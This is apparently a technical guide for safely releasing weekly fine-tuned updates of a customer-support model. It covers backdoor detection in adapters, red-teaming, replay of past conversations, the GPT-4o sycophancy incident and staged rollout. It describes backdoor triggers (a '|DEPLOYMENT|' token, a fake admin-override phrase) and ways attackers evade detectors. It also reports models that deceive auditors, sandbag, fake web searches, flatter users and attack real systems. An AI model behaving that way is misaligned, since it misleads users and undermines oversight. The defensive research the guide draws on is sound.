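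Adding likely triggers to the test set helps only if someone guesses the right kind. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions backdoors whose trigger consists of several short strings spread across a conversation. Developers therefore need methods that don't require them to know the trigger.

### An agent that audits the update

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, built an agent that investigates one fine-tuning job and gives it a risk score from 0 to 10. They designed it for companies that let customers fine-tune a model through an online service, where the customer may be the attacker. The agent has access to the training data and to the model before and after training. It can:

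- read individual examples, or have another model go through the whole dataset in chunks and copy out anything suspicious;
- send the same system prompt and question to both models and compare the answers;
- run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, either unchanged or with a suspected trigger added;
- write code, for example to encode questions and decode answers.

The agent uses the training data to decide what to ask. In one audit, it read three examples written in a cipher, worked out the cipher, and used it to ask the original and fine-tuned models a harmful question. The original model couldn't make sense of the question, but the fine-tuned model answered it, revealing a problem that asking in plain English would have missed.

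The team tested eight attacks on OpenAI's GPT models. Two made the model obey harmful requests under a particular system prompt, and two taught it to answer them in code. One trained it on insecure code, and another did the same but only behind a trigger. The last two used subliminal learning from a misaligned model and a dataset in which 1% of the examples were adversarial. There were also five harmless jobs. Claude Sonnet 4 audited each of the 13 models 20 times with each set of tools:

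| What the agent could use | Attacks caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
| Unchanged benchmark | 19.4% |
| Training data | 23.1% |
| Training data, questions and adapted benchmark | 47.7% |
| All tools | 56.2% |

The 56.2% figure depends heavily on a single audit. Each set of tools had only 100 audits of harmless jobs, so a 1% false-positive rate means one false alarm. With a threshold strict enough to avoid it, the agent would have caught only 6.2% of attacks.

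Combining audits worked better. A second agent read the reports of ten audits, investigated further and gave its own score. Using only the training data and questions, it caught 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit. But with no false alarms in 100 audits, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3%, and the uncertainty is greater than this suggests because the audits covered only five harmless models.

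Some of the false alarms were partly justified, because harmless training had weakened the model's refusals. The support company should let the agent query the incumbent as well as the base model, so that it can tell new faults from those that every update shares.

The agent gave some of its highest scores to the job with a trigger, but that trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, which stands out in the data. Egler and colleagues expect that the agent could miss triggers based on meaning. Subliminal learning was the attack it caught least often. They tested only supervised fine-tuning, so it's unclear whether the agent would detect poisoned ratings. An attacker might also plant text telling the agent that the dataset is safe, although the team's own attempts to distract it failed.

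A simple audit took several minutes and cost about $1, so a weekly audit combining ten of them would probably cost little more than $10. If the company trains each adapter from the last one, the agent also needs the earlier batches, because a backdoor they planted can persist in later adapters. A newer model than Sonnet 4 may catch more attacks, but the company would have to measure the new model's false alarms again.

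### Detection from the weights alone

A company that downloads an adapter usually can't inspect its training data. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that examines only the adapter's weights, without running the model. The method uses one layer's attention, the part of a model that combines information from different tokens. Attention has four matrices, called projections. The query and key projections determine which tokens matter to each other, the value projection determines what information to take from them, and the output projection passes on the result.

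The adapter changes each projection by BA. As with the gradients in GradSentry, this change breaks down into independent directions with sizes σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ. The method calculates five statistics for each projection:

- the largest size, σ₁;
- the overall size, √(σ₁² + … + σᵣ²), called the Frobenius norm;
- the largest direction's share, σ₁/Σσ;
- the entropy, −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, which is GradSentry's score without the division by log 16;
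- the kurtosis of the entries in BA, which is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest.

The team expected a backdoor to concentrate the change in a few directions, because it links a trigger to a reply by a simple rule. For example, if the change has sizes of 8, 1 and 1 in three directions, the largest makes up a 0.8 share of the total and the entropy is 0.64. If the sizes are 4, 3 and 3, the change is more evenly spread, so the share falls to 0.4 and the entropy rises to 1.09.

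Five statistics for four projections make 20 numbers, x₁ to x₂₀. After putting them on a common scale, a logistic classifier combines them into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₂₀x₂₀))

The classifier learns b and the w values from adapters already labelled clean or poisoned, and flags any new adapter that scores above a threshold of about 0.4. The team trained a separate classifier for each of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B, using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, then tested it on 50 clean and 50 poisoned unseen adapters. All three classified every test adapter correctly.

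The test adapters were new, but they used the same attacks as the training set. In both sets, the trigger was either the rare token "cf" or the phrase "Important update:", and 1%, 3% or 5% of the examples were poisoned. So the 100% figure shows that the classifier recognises these attacks in new adapters, but not that it would recognise a date trigger or a backdoor from a batch with 0.5% poisoned examples.

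The clean test adapters came from four datasets that the classifier had also seen in training. The classifier might flag the support company's adapters simply because they were trained on unfamiliar data. Even for familiar datasets, zero false alarms among 50 clean adapters is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 5.8%, or about three false alarms a year with weekly updates. The company would also have to train its own collection of clean and poisoned adapters before using the method, because each classifier works for only one model family.

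### Behavioural tests and weight norms compared

Lelle tested two other kinds of detector on the same adapters. The behavioural detector puts 21 phrases, one at a time, in front of known injections and counts how often each phrase makes the adapter classify them as harmless. It flags an adapter if the most effective phrase's success rate exceeds the average by more than 2.5 percentage points. The weight-norm detector calculates the Frobenius norm of the change to each of 196 matrices, adjusts it for the matrix's dimensions, and measures how much the adjusted norms vary.

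Both detectors perfectly separated 30 poisoned adapters from four clean ones before Lelle changed the conditions. A ranking score of 1 in the table means that every poisoned adapter scored higher than every clean one, and 0.5 is chance.

| Conditions | Behavioural detector | Weight-norm detector |
|---|---|---|
| Original: Qwen with 1.5 billion weights, adapter rank 16 | Caught 30 of 30 | Caught 30 of 30 |
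| No test phrases that mention an RFC | Caught 25 of 30 | Not affected |
| Qwen with 7 billion weights | Caught 6 of 6 with the old threshold | Ranking score of 0.65 |
| Llama with 1 billion weights | Caught 3 of 3 with the old threshold | Ranking score of 0.56 |
| Adapter rank 8 | Not reported | Old threshold caught 0 of 3 |
| Adapter rank 32 | Not reported | Old threshold flagged all 3 clean adapters |

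The weight-norm detector failed on the larger Qwen model because changing the random seed altered the norms more than the poison did. On Llama, the average norm still separated poisoned and clean adapters perfectly, but a developer couldn't have known in advance which statistic to use. A company can calibrate the detector for its own model and adapter rank, but that may not be enough on a larger model, since none of the 19 weight statistics Lelle tried scored above 0.70 on the larger Qwen.

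The behavioural detector carried over better between models, but its results depend on which test phrases are used. Lelle repeated the attack with the trigger "system override authorized by admin token A7X". When none of the test phrases resembled the trigger, the gap was 2.9 points for a clean adapter and 1.9, 2.5 and 3.1 points for the three poisoned ones, so it did not distinguish the poisoned adapters from the clean one.

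It is also hard to predict which part of a trigger a model will learn. After training on the same poisoned examples, Qwen responded to "RFC", while Llama responded to "per". Lelle had included "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" as a meaningless phrase that should have no effect, but it set off the Llama backdoor at least 85% of the time because it starts with the token "per".

Lelle's results also conflict with the idea that backdoors concentrate in a few directions. Statistics that measured this concentration directly had ranking scores of only 0.52 to 0.64. The kind of backdoor may explain the difference, since Lelle's changed a classification, while the adapters in the February study seem to have learned to output a fixed word. The backdoor's location may matter too. Lelle replaced the output of one projection in the feed-forward layers with the clean adapter's output, and the backdoor's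 success rate fell from 73% to 3%. Doing the same for the attention value projection never brought it below 47%. A detector that reads only attention matrices could miss such a backdoor.

### Searching for the trigger itself

Other methods try to recover the trigger. Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner has a model generate text, which may repeat poisoned examples the model has memorised, and then looks for recurring strings. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean models.

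The scanner may do much worse when the trigger is a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts related to Harry Potter, and it would not have triggered the backdoor.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a way to find a trigger without running the model, by using the weights to rank every token in the vocabulary. In two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. But the method found none of 16 backdoors when an attacker kept them out of the layers it scans and filled those layers with other changes.

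That attack requires control over how the model is trained, which a supplier or an insider may have but a customer does not. Weight checks are therefore easier to evade in downloaded adapters than in adapters the company trains itself.

The support company also has the training batch, an advantage that Lelle's defender lacked. If a customer planted a backdoor with a fixed phrase, that phrase should appear in the batch. The company could take 500 phrases that are unusually common there, add each to the start of 20 refund requests that the assistant should decline, and count how many the candidate and the incumbent approve. This would take 20,000 answers across the two models, and the company could reject any candidate that starts approving refunds after one phrase. The test would miss triggers that depend on a topic or on several phrases together.

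### LoRAScan: rejecting suspicious inputs

A developer can also watch for the trigger after release. Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*, check each prompt before the model answers it. They use the numbers that the adapter's matrix A produces for each token, because a trigger tends to cause a sharp spike at a few tokens. For each matrix that has an adapter attached, they calculate:

s = M × log(1 + M/ā)

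M is the size of the largest response to any token in the prompt, and ā is the average. When M is 6, the score is 11.7 if ā is 1 and 6.6 if ā is 3.

Before release, LoRAScan processes 40 ordinary prompts and selects the 5% of adapted matrices whose scores vary least. It puts those scores on a common scale, averages them for each prompt, and sets a threshold above the normal range. It then rejects any prompt that scores above the threshold. The defender doesn't need poisoned examples or knowledge of the trigger.

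Across 75 poisoned adapters for five models, LoRAScan rejected 98.49% of prompts containing a trigger and accepted 96.59% of clean ones. Detection depended heavily on the choice of matrices to monitor. Monitoring a random 5% of the matrices caught only 54.9% of triggers, and monitoring every matrix caught 81.2%.

Rejecting 3.41% of clean prompts would turn away about 34,000 of the support company's customers a week, assuming one prompt per conversation. If 20 of that week's conversations contained the trigger, fewer than one rejection in 1,700 would be correct. The threshold would have rejected only about 0.1% of clean prompts if their scores had been normally distributed, so the company should set its own threshold using real support conversations.

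The company could also answer flagged prompts with the adapter switched off instead of rejecting them. Some customers would get outdated answers, but the backdoor in the adapter would have no effect. This works only if the base model is clean and the company keeps the adapter separate from it.

The check takes about 30 milliseconds per prompt, or roughly eight hours for a million prompts. It doesn't apply to updates that change all the weights, such as Cursor's. Obidov and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the adapter to produce smaller spikes.

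### LoRA-Patch: correcting the refusal direction

Some backdoors work by switching off refusals. Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-Patch*, try to counter them using the model's refusal direction. At each layer, a model represents a prompt as a long list of numbers, called its activations. The refusal direction is the average difference between the activations for harmful and harmless requests:

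r = average(h for harmful requests) − average(h for harmless requests)

Adding more of this direction to the activations makes a model more likely to refuse. The team calculates it for the trusted base model and for the same model with the suspect adapter, then measures how far apart the two directions point:

drift = 1 − cos(angle between r(base) and r(adapter))

A drift of 0 means the directions are the same, and 1 means they are at right angles. On Llama-3.1-8B, five poisoned adapters drifted much further than a clean one.

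To correct the drift, LoRA-Patch scales both directions to length 1, giving b for the base model and c for the adapted one. It then finds the part of c that b doesn't account for, scales that to length 1 as well, and calls it o. While the model writes its answer, the patch changes the activations in the last eight layers:

new h = h + 1.1b + 0.6o

For example, if b is (1, 0) and c is (0.6, 0.8), the drift is 0.4. The component of c perpendicular to b is (0, 0.8), so o is (0, 1) and the patch adds (1.1, 0.6). Most of the patch lies along b, the trusted model's direction, and the rest adjusts for the adapter.

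The patch took about 15 seconds to build and needed no retraining, but it often failed to stop the attack. With adapters trained on school maths for Llama-3-8B, the average success rate of five backdoors fell from 77% to 39%, while maths accuracy fell by two points. With adapters trained on common-sense questions for Mistral-7B, the average success rate fell only from 79% to 71%. An attacker who knew about the defence could weaken it by penalising drift during training, which lowered the average relative reduction in attack success from 56% to 22%.

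Huo and colleagues tested only backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests. A backdoor that approves refunds may hardly affect the refusal direction, so the patch might have no effect on it. The company is better off rejecting a suspect adapter than patching it.

Measuring the drift could still be useful as a weekly check, but a large drift doesn't prove there is a backdoor. Given Cao and colleagues' results on harmless data, a clean support adapter might drift more than a clean maths adapter. The company should compare each candidate's drift with that of its earlier adapters and treat a jump as a reason to investigate.

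### How many alarms are real

Suppose a test has a 1% false-positive rate and catches half of all backdoors, roughly like the auditing agent with all its tools. If no update is poisoned, a company that updates weekly will get about one false alarm every two years. A company that updates every five hours will test 1,752 candidates a year and get about 17.5 false alarms.

If each alarm blocks one update, both companies lose about 1% of their updates to false alarms, which delays each by less than four days a year in total. But the company that updates more often has to investigate a false alarm every three weeks, compared with every two years for the other.

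Suppose that one update in 100 contains a backdoor. Out of 10,000 updates, the test catches 50 of the 100 poisoned ones and also flags 99 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only 50 of the 149 flagged updates, or about a third, are poisoned. If one update in 1,000 is poisoned, the proportion falls to about 5%.

The support company should therefore investigate an alarm before concluding that it has been attacked. It can keep the incumbent model for another week while it repeats the audit and retrains without the suspect examples. Even if two alarms in three are false, catching a backdoor that approves refunds is worth the delay.

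Passing the test is weak evidence that an update is clean. In the same example, 50 of the 9,851 updates that pass are poisoned, so a pass only lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1% to 0.5%. Accepting more false alarms would not help much, because raising the agent's false-positive rate from 1% to 5% increased detection only from 56.2% to 60.1%. With weekly updates, the higher rate would mean 2.6 false alarms a year instead of 0.52.

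A second detector would help more if it examined something different from the first. For example, one attack is less likely to evade both an audit of the training data and a check of prompts at run time.

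## Red-team stages and the decision to release

A candidate model enters the red-team stages after passing the evaluation gate and the search for backdoors. Those checks rely largely on questions written in advance, so they measure known faults well but can miss faults nobody thought of. They also rarely show how the model behaves twenty messages into a conversation with a customer who keeps pushing. The red-team stages let people and other models improvise their questions before release.

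| Stage | What it can find that fixed tests miss | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Automated attack | New wordings that break a rule | One night |
| Behaviour audit | Faults that develop over many messages or involve tools | One night |
| Replay of past conversations | New habits in ordinary use | One night |
| Expert conversation | Changes in tone or judgement that nobody measures | Half a day |
| Outside testers | Faults that the company's own staff overlook | Two weeks |
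| Opt-in trial | Effects on real problems over several days | One week |

The times are rough estimates for the support company. Outside testing and an opt-in trial take too long for a weekly schedule, so the company can't run the full sequence for every update.

### Automated attacks and behaviour audits

In an automated attack, one model plays a hostile customer. It receives a goal, such as getting a refund without an order number, sends a message, reads the reply and tries another approach. The attack is worth repeating after an update, because wording that failed against the incumbent may work on the candidate. The company should count attempts as well as successes. An attack that works 1% of the time will usually fail in a single test, but a customer who tries it 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

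The result also depends on the attacker. *ANCHOR* (2026) reports that existing auditor models asked to play a malicious user either refuse or fail to draw out harmful behaviour, which makes the target look safer than it is. The company should therefore try its attacker on a deliberately weakened assistant first. If the attacker can't draw harmful behaviour out of that assistant, its failure to do so with the candidate is only weak evidence that the candidate is safe.

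A behaviour audit looks for faults that appear without an attack, such as deception. In Petri, a 2025 framework, a researcher states a suspicion, for example that the assistant claims to have sent refunds that failed. An auditor model then invents a situation, talks to the assistant over many turns and makes up the results of the assistant's tool calls. A companion tool, Bloom, examines one behaviour in more depth. *ANCHOR* notes that autonomous agents audited Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 before its release.

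*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such agents work on 56 models built with hidden behaviours, some subtle and some obvious, and trained in various ways not to confess. The investigating agent did best with tools that had other models write many different prompts for the target. Its success varied greatly with how the target was trained. It found behaviours more easily in models trained on synthetic documents than in models trained on demonstrations, and less easily in models that were better trained not to confess.

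The support company's adapters learn from demonstrations, which is the harder case, but nobody has trained its assistant to conceal a habit it picked up by accident. The company can test its audit by training a few adapters with known faults, such as always recommending one courier, and counting how many the audit finds. It should also run every scenario on the incumbent for comparison.

### Replaying past conversations

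An invented scenario can show that a fault is possible but not how often customers will meet it. Replay estimates this from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does it:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the model in service, and cut each one off after a user's message.
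2. Have the candidate write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Write a fixed grading prompt for each kind, old or new, and count how often it occurs.
5. After release, run the same graders on real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content and deceiving users about tool use. Where OpenAI's older tests allowed a comparison, 13 rates of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, while the older tests, which used prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, correctly predicted seven.

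Replay can also reveal faults that no existing test covers. GPT-5.1 introduced "calculator hacking", in which the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The team later audited replayed conversations and found that this method would have revealed the behavior before release. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one fault, which was fairly common.

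Forecasts of exact rates were less reliable. For GPT-5.4, replay predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. The main cause seems to have been a mismatch between the replay system and the live one. Without such mismatches, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

Across all 20 categories, replay did no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, because many of those rates hardly changed. A weekly adapter usually changes less than a new GPT model does. The support company should therefore use replay to detect large changes, and also replay the same conversations with the incumbent so that faults in the replay system affect both models.

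The greatest advantage of testing with replayed conversations is realism. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to distinguish tests from real use, it classed 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. For OpenAI's ordinary tests, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions.

Artificial tests can also make a model look worse than it is. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied handled warnings and restrictions worse in safety tests than in similar real situations. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. A correct description shifted the results substantially, and a wrong one shifted them in the opposite direction. Some failures may therefore come from an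 agent's wrong guess about what the test is for.

Replay is harder when the model uses tools. The candidate must not send real refunds during a test, so another model has to imitate the refund system. Williams and colleagues studied this using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave the imitating model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only access to network services. With this help, a judge that had to pick the real session from a pair chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without it, the judge chose the imitation 11.6% of the time.

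The support company can replay conversations from the 5% of customers whose data it never uses for training. These customers have about 50,000 conversations a week, though the company can replay fewer once it leaves out anyone who hasn't agreed to this use. If a fault affects one conversation in 10,000, 50,000 replays would contain five cases on average, and the chance of seeing none is under 1%. If it affects one in 100,000, or ten customers a week, the replays would miss it 61% of the time, so the company still needs deliberate attacks to find rare, serious faults.

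### Experts, outside testers and volunteers

Experienced staff can notice a change that no score measures, such as an assistant that has started agreeing with angry customers too quickly. Five support agents could hold 100 conversations with the candidate model in half a day. They would almost certainly see a fault that occurs in one conversation in ten, but would have only about a 10% chance of seeing one that occurs in one in 1,000. Expert conversations are therefore a good way to find changes in the model's general manner, but they usually miss rare faults.

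The agents should talk to both the incumbent and candidate models without knowing which is which, because people who expect something new tend to find it. Part of the session should be open-ended, and part should cover named risks such as flattery, false assurances and giving in to pressure.

Outside testers suspect different problems than internal staff do and have less stake in the release date. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined GPT-5 before release. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that the model sometimes gave auditors false measurements, broke explicit promises not to use forbidden tools and deliberately underperformed to avoid losing abilities. It did these things less often than o3, an earlier OpenAI model. Finding such faults takes elaborate scenarios that a support company's staff would be unlikely to think of.

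Testers also need time. Apollo received one early version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January and another two days later. According to the system card that Ivanov quotes, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model mentioned so often that it might be in a test that Apollo didn't expect to learn much without substantial further experiments. Models now often suspect that they are being tested, which makes a pass weaker evidence of how they will behave in real use. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 suspected this in 96% of the runs of one test.

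Outside testers rarely have access to production conversations. They can replay public ones, but the resulting forecasts are less accurate. Williams and colleagues' forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average when they used WildChat, whose conversations date from 2023 and 2024, and by a factor of 1.75 when they used OpenAI's own recent data.

An opt-in trial gives the candidate model to customers who have volunteered and know it is new, whereas a staged release includes customers who never agreed to test anything. Volunteers bring real problems, return over several days and can explain what bothered them. But they tend to be enthusiasts, so their approval is weaker evidence than their complaints.

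### Which updates need every stage

Every weekly update should go through automated attack, a behaviour audit, replay and a short session with experts. Models do most of this work, so it adds about a day. A company that updates every five hours, as Cursor does, can't hold an expert session for each version. It could instead hold one a day on the latest version, and accept that users might be exposed to a fault for up to a day before an expert tests the model.

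The support company should run the full sequence, including outside testers and volunteers, after any of these events:

| Event | Why earlier results may no longer hold |
|---|---|
| A new reward signal, or a new weight for an old one | The model may learn other behaviour that earns the reward |
| A new data source or supplier | The data may contain poison or habits that the filters don't recognise |
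| A new tool or permission | A mistake that used to produce a wrong sentence can now send money |
| A new base model or training method | Old refusals and corrections may not carry over |
| A new group of users | Past conversations don't represent them |
| Several of the company's own changes in one update | Small effects can add up |
| Three months since the last full review | Weekly changes accumulate |

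The company needs to test its own changes together as well as separately. Suppose it changes the reward, the customer memory and the data in one update, and each change raises undue agreement by 0.8 percentage points. No single change would exceed a 1-point limit, but together they add 2.4 points, or more if they reinforce one another. To find the cause, the company can train three more versions, each without one of the changes.

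Leading developers' published procedures focus on more dangerous models. In May 2025, OpenAI tested for severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, when a model might be at the frontier. It red-teamed frontier models and risky new products. An update that changed only a chatbot's manner could fall outside both categories.

Anthropic's procedures also start before public release. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review that takes place before the company uses a model internally, and it discusses unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the system card for Anthropic's November update of its Mythos model to version 5.2 presented alignment risk as a change from the earlier assessment. Presenting risk this way saves work, but it can miss losses that build up over several versions, as can a gate that compares a new model only with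 the incumbent.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to test rigorously and guard against models that underperform on purpose. Developers' safety margins must also allow for changes and uncertainty, according to a summary by Apollo Research (2026).

A company could satisfy rules aimed at catastrophic risk and still release an assistant that flatters its customers. The support company's list therefore goes further than those rules in one respect, requiring the full sequence for a new reward signal even if the assistant becomes no more capable.

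### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI made a mistake of this kind with GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it in unusual detail. The company had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each update, it typically tested many small changes separately, combined them in one model and evaluated the result.

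The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought the ratings probably made the shift worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory increased sycophancy in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI's account doesn't include an experiment that separates these causes.

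The combined model generally did well in offline tests, including tests of behaviour, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not told them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about its tone and style. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but had not yet made that research part of the release process.

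OpenAI then had to choose between the testers' impressions and the quantitative results. It released the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concluded on Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm quickly because it didn't require replacing the model. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, taking about 24 hours to keep the service stable.

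In its first statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The longer account promised several changes. Faults such as deception, hallucination and an unsuitable personality could now block a release, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. OpenAI would also:

- add sycophancy tests to the review;
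- give hands-on testing more weight;
- offer some new versions to volunteers first;
- announce small updates too, and list their known limitations.

Fortune (2025) reported that experts saw no easy fix for sycophancy, because fully addressing it would require larger changes to how developers train models.

#### Whether the changes lasted

OpenAI kept at least some of these promises. Its GPT-5 system card, published in August 2025, lists less sycophancy among the model's main improvements. In October, OpenAI published safety tests for an incremental update to ChatGPT's default model, comparing the 15 August and 3 October versions. The new test sets covered emotional reliance, which had been only a research topic in April. More than 170 mental health experts helped with the update, and OpenAI reported 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its desired behaviour. OpenAI has since added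 replay to its pre-release review, according to its announcement of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

Other evidence is less reassuring. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025 with calculator hacking, a form of deception, six months after promising to treat deception as a reason to block a launch. After the release, OpenAI also took no action on the first signs of the goblin habit, which shows how easily a company can set aside an odd observation when no metric has crossed its limit.

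OpenAI's promise about qualitative warnings is the hardest to check. Outsiders can see the updates it releases, but they usually don't hear about a candidate it held back because testers disliked it.

### When a tester's warning should stop a release

The argument for a veto starts with the costs. If the support company holds back a good candidate, customers use the incumbent for another week. If it releases a bad one, the fault can reach a million conversations before anyone responds. Let p be the chance that a warning is right, L the harm from releasing a bad candidate and C the cost of delaying a good one. Holding the candidate back is better when:

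p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + L)

If the harm would be 20 times the cost of a delay, the company should hold back any candidate with more than a 4.8% chance of having the fault. But a delay costs more if the update corrects wrong refund advice that thousands of customers are receiving. L might then be only twice C, and the threshold would rise to 33%.

Good test results should lower p only if they would have been worse if the warning were right. OpenAI's A/B test did not meet this condition. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and a flattering model can do well on all of them. The model had also been trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The favourable A/B results were therefore poor evidence that the testers were wrong.

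Suppose a warning about flattery has a 10% chance of being right. If the A/B test would look good whether or not the warning is right, a good result leaves the chance at 10%. That is above the 4.8% threshold, so the company should hold the candidate back. Suppose staff then write a test for flattery that fails 80% of flattering candidates and passes 95% of the others. If the candidate passes, the chance falls to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.855), or 2.3%, which is below the threshold, and the company can release it.

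The main objection to a veto is that it would block too many good candidates. Suppose five testers examine each candidate, and each has a 5% chance of feeling uneasy about a good one. At least one of them would object to 23% of good candidates, which would block about 12 updates a year. Requiring two objections would reduce that to about one a year. But if each tester has a 40% chance of noticing a real fault, it would also reduce the share of bad candidates stopped from 92% to 66%. Real testers influence one another, so they should record their impressions before comparing them.

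The GPT-4o warning looks clearer in hindsight than it was at the time. The testers didn't agree on what was wrong, and OpenAI didn't report in its account how many earlier updates had also felt slightly off but turned out fine. Without that number, nobody can calculate how many good updates a veto would have blocked. The support company should log every warning and its outcome, so that within a year or two it has some idea of how often its testers are right.

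A single warning should therefore pause a release for up to two days while the company investigates. The tester writes down what seemed wrong and gives examples. Staff then turn the complaint into a test and run it on the incumbent and the candidate, using replayed conversations where possible. If the complaint is too vague for that, the tester can look at 20 unlabelled pairs of answers and try to pick the candidate's answer in each. Someone guessing would get 15 or more right about 2% of the time. A high score shows that the model has changed in a way the tester can recognise, but not that the change is harmful.

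After the pause, the company should keep the incumbent if the new test confirms the fault, or if a second tester independently reports the same problem and no existing test would detect it. A complaint about style alone shouldn't block a release, and neither should one that a good test has contradicted. For example, if a tester thinks answers about refunds have become less accurate but 920 paired prompts show no loss, the prompts are better evidence. If the possible harm is serious and hard to reverse, such as encouraging a distressed customer to do something dangerous, one credible warning should be enough to block the release until someone rules out the problem.

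In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise against dismissing a bad result because the scenario was artificial. They studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during a security test. In their reconstructions, the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

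The person who makes the final decision should not be responsible for meeting the release date. If that person overrules a tester's warning, they should record the reason and name an observation that would prove the tester right, such as a rise in replies that agree with a customer's false claim. Staff can then watch for it from the first hour of the release.

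## Staged release and rollback

Tests before release can't fully show how customers will react to a new version of the model. The company should therefore release it to a few customers first, increase the share of customers in steps, and keep the previous version ready to restore. This limits how many people are affected by a fault the tests missed. Restoring the previous version takes the faulty one out of service, but the conversations it produced remain, and the company may already be training later updates on them.

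### Shadow running

In shadow running, the candidate receives a copy of live conversations and writes replies, but customers see only the incumbent's replies. Replaying saved conversations tests similar behaviour, but shadow running also tests the real servers under real load, with the prompt and filters the candidate will use. It can reveal slow replies, malformed tool calls and differences between the test system and the live one. Such a difference seems to have spoiled OpenAI's replay forecast for calculator hacking.

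The company could shadow 10% of its traffic for a day, which is about 14,300 conversations. It would have to pay for the extra replies and simulate the candidate's tool calls so that no real refunds go out. It should also leave out customers who haven't agreed to this use. In its replay study, OpenAI analysed only ChatGPT conversations from users who allow their data to be used for model improvement.

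Shadow running tests the candidate one reply at a time, because customers see and respond only to the incumbent's replies. If the candidate gives in to angry customers after several messages, this fault may not appear until customers talk to it directly.

### Widening the release in steps

If a fault occurs in a fraction p of conversations, the chance of seeing at least one case in n conversations is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 95% gives:

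n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p

For a harm that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, n is about 30,000. The waiting time depends on the candidate's share of the company's 1,000,000 weekly conversations:

| Fault occurs once in | Conversations needed | At 1% of traffic | At 10% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 5 hours | 30 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 2 days | 5 hours | 1 hour |
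| 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 weeks | 2 days | 10 hours |
| 100,000 | 300,000 | 30 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 days |

Three weeks at 1% is too long for a company that updates weekly. It could instead run the candidate at 1% for one day, 10% for two days and 50% for one day before releasing it to everyone. The first three days supply the 30,000 conversations. The day at 1% is still worthwhile because common faults appear within hours, while few customers are exposed.

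Releasing the candidate model to a small share of customers mainly limits the harm done while staff respond. Suppose a harm occurs once in 10,000 conversations and staff take a day to act after the first case. During that day, the harm would affect another 14 customers on average if everyone had the candidate, but only one or two if 10% did.

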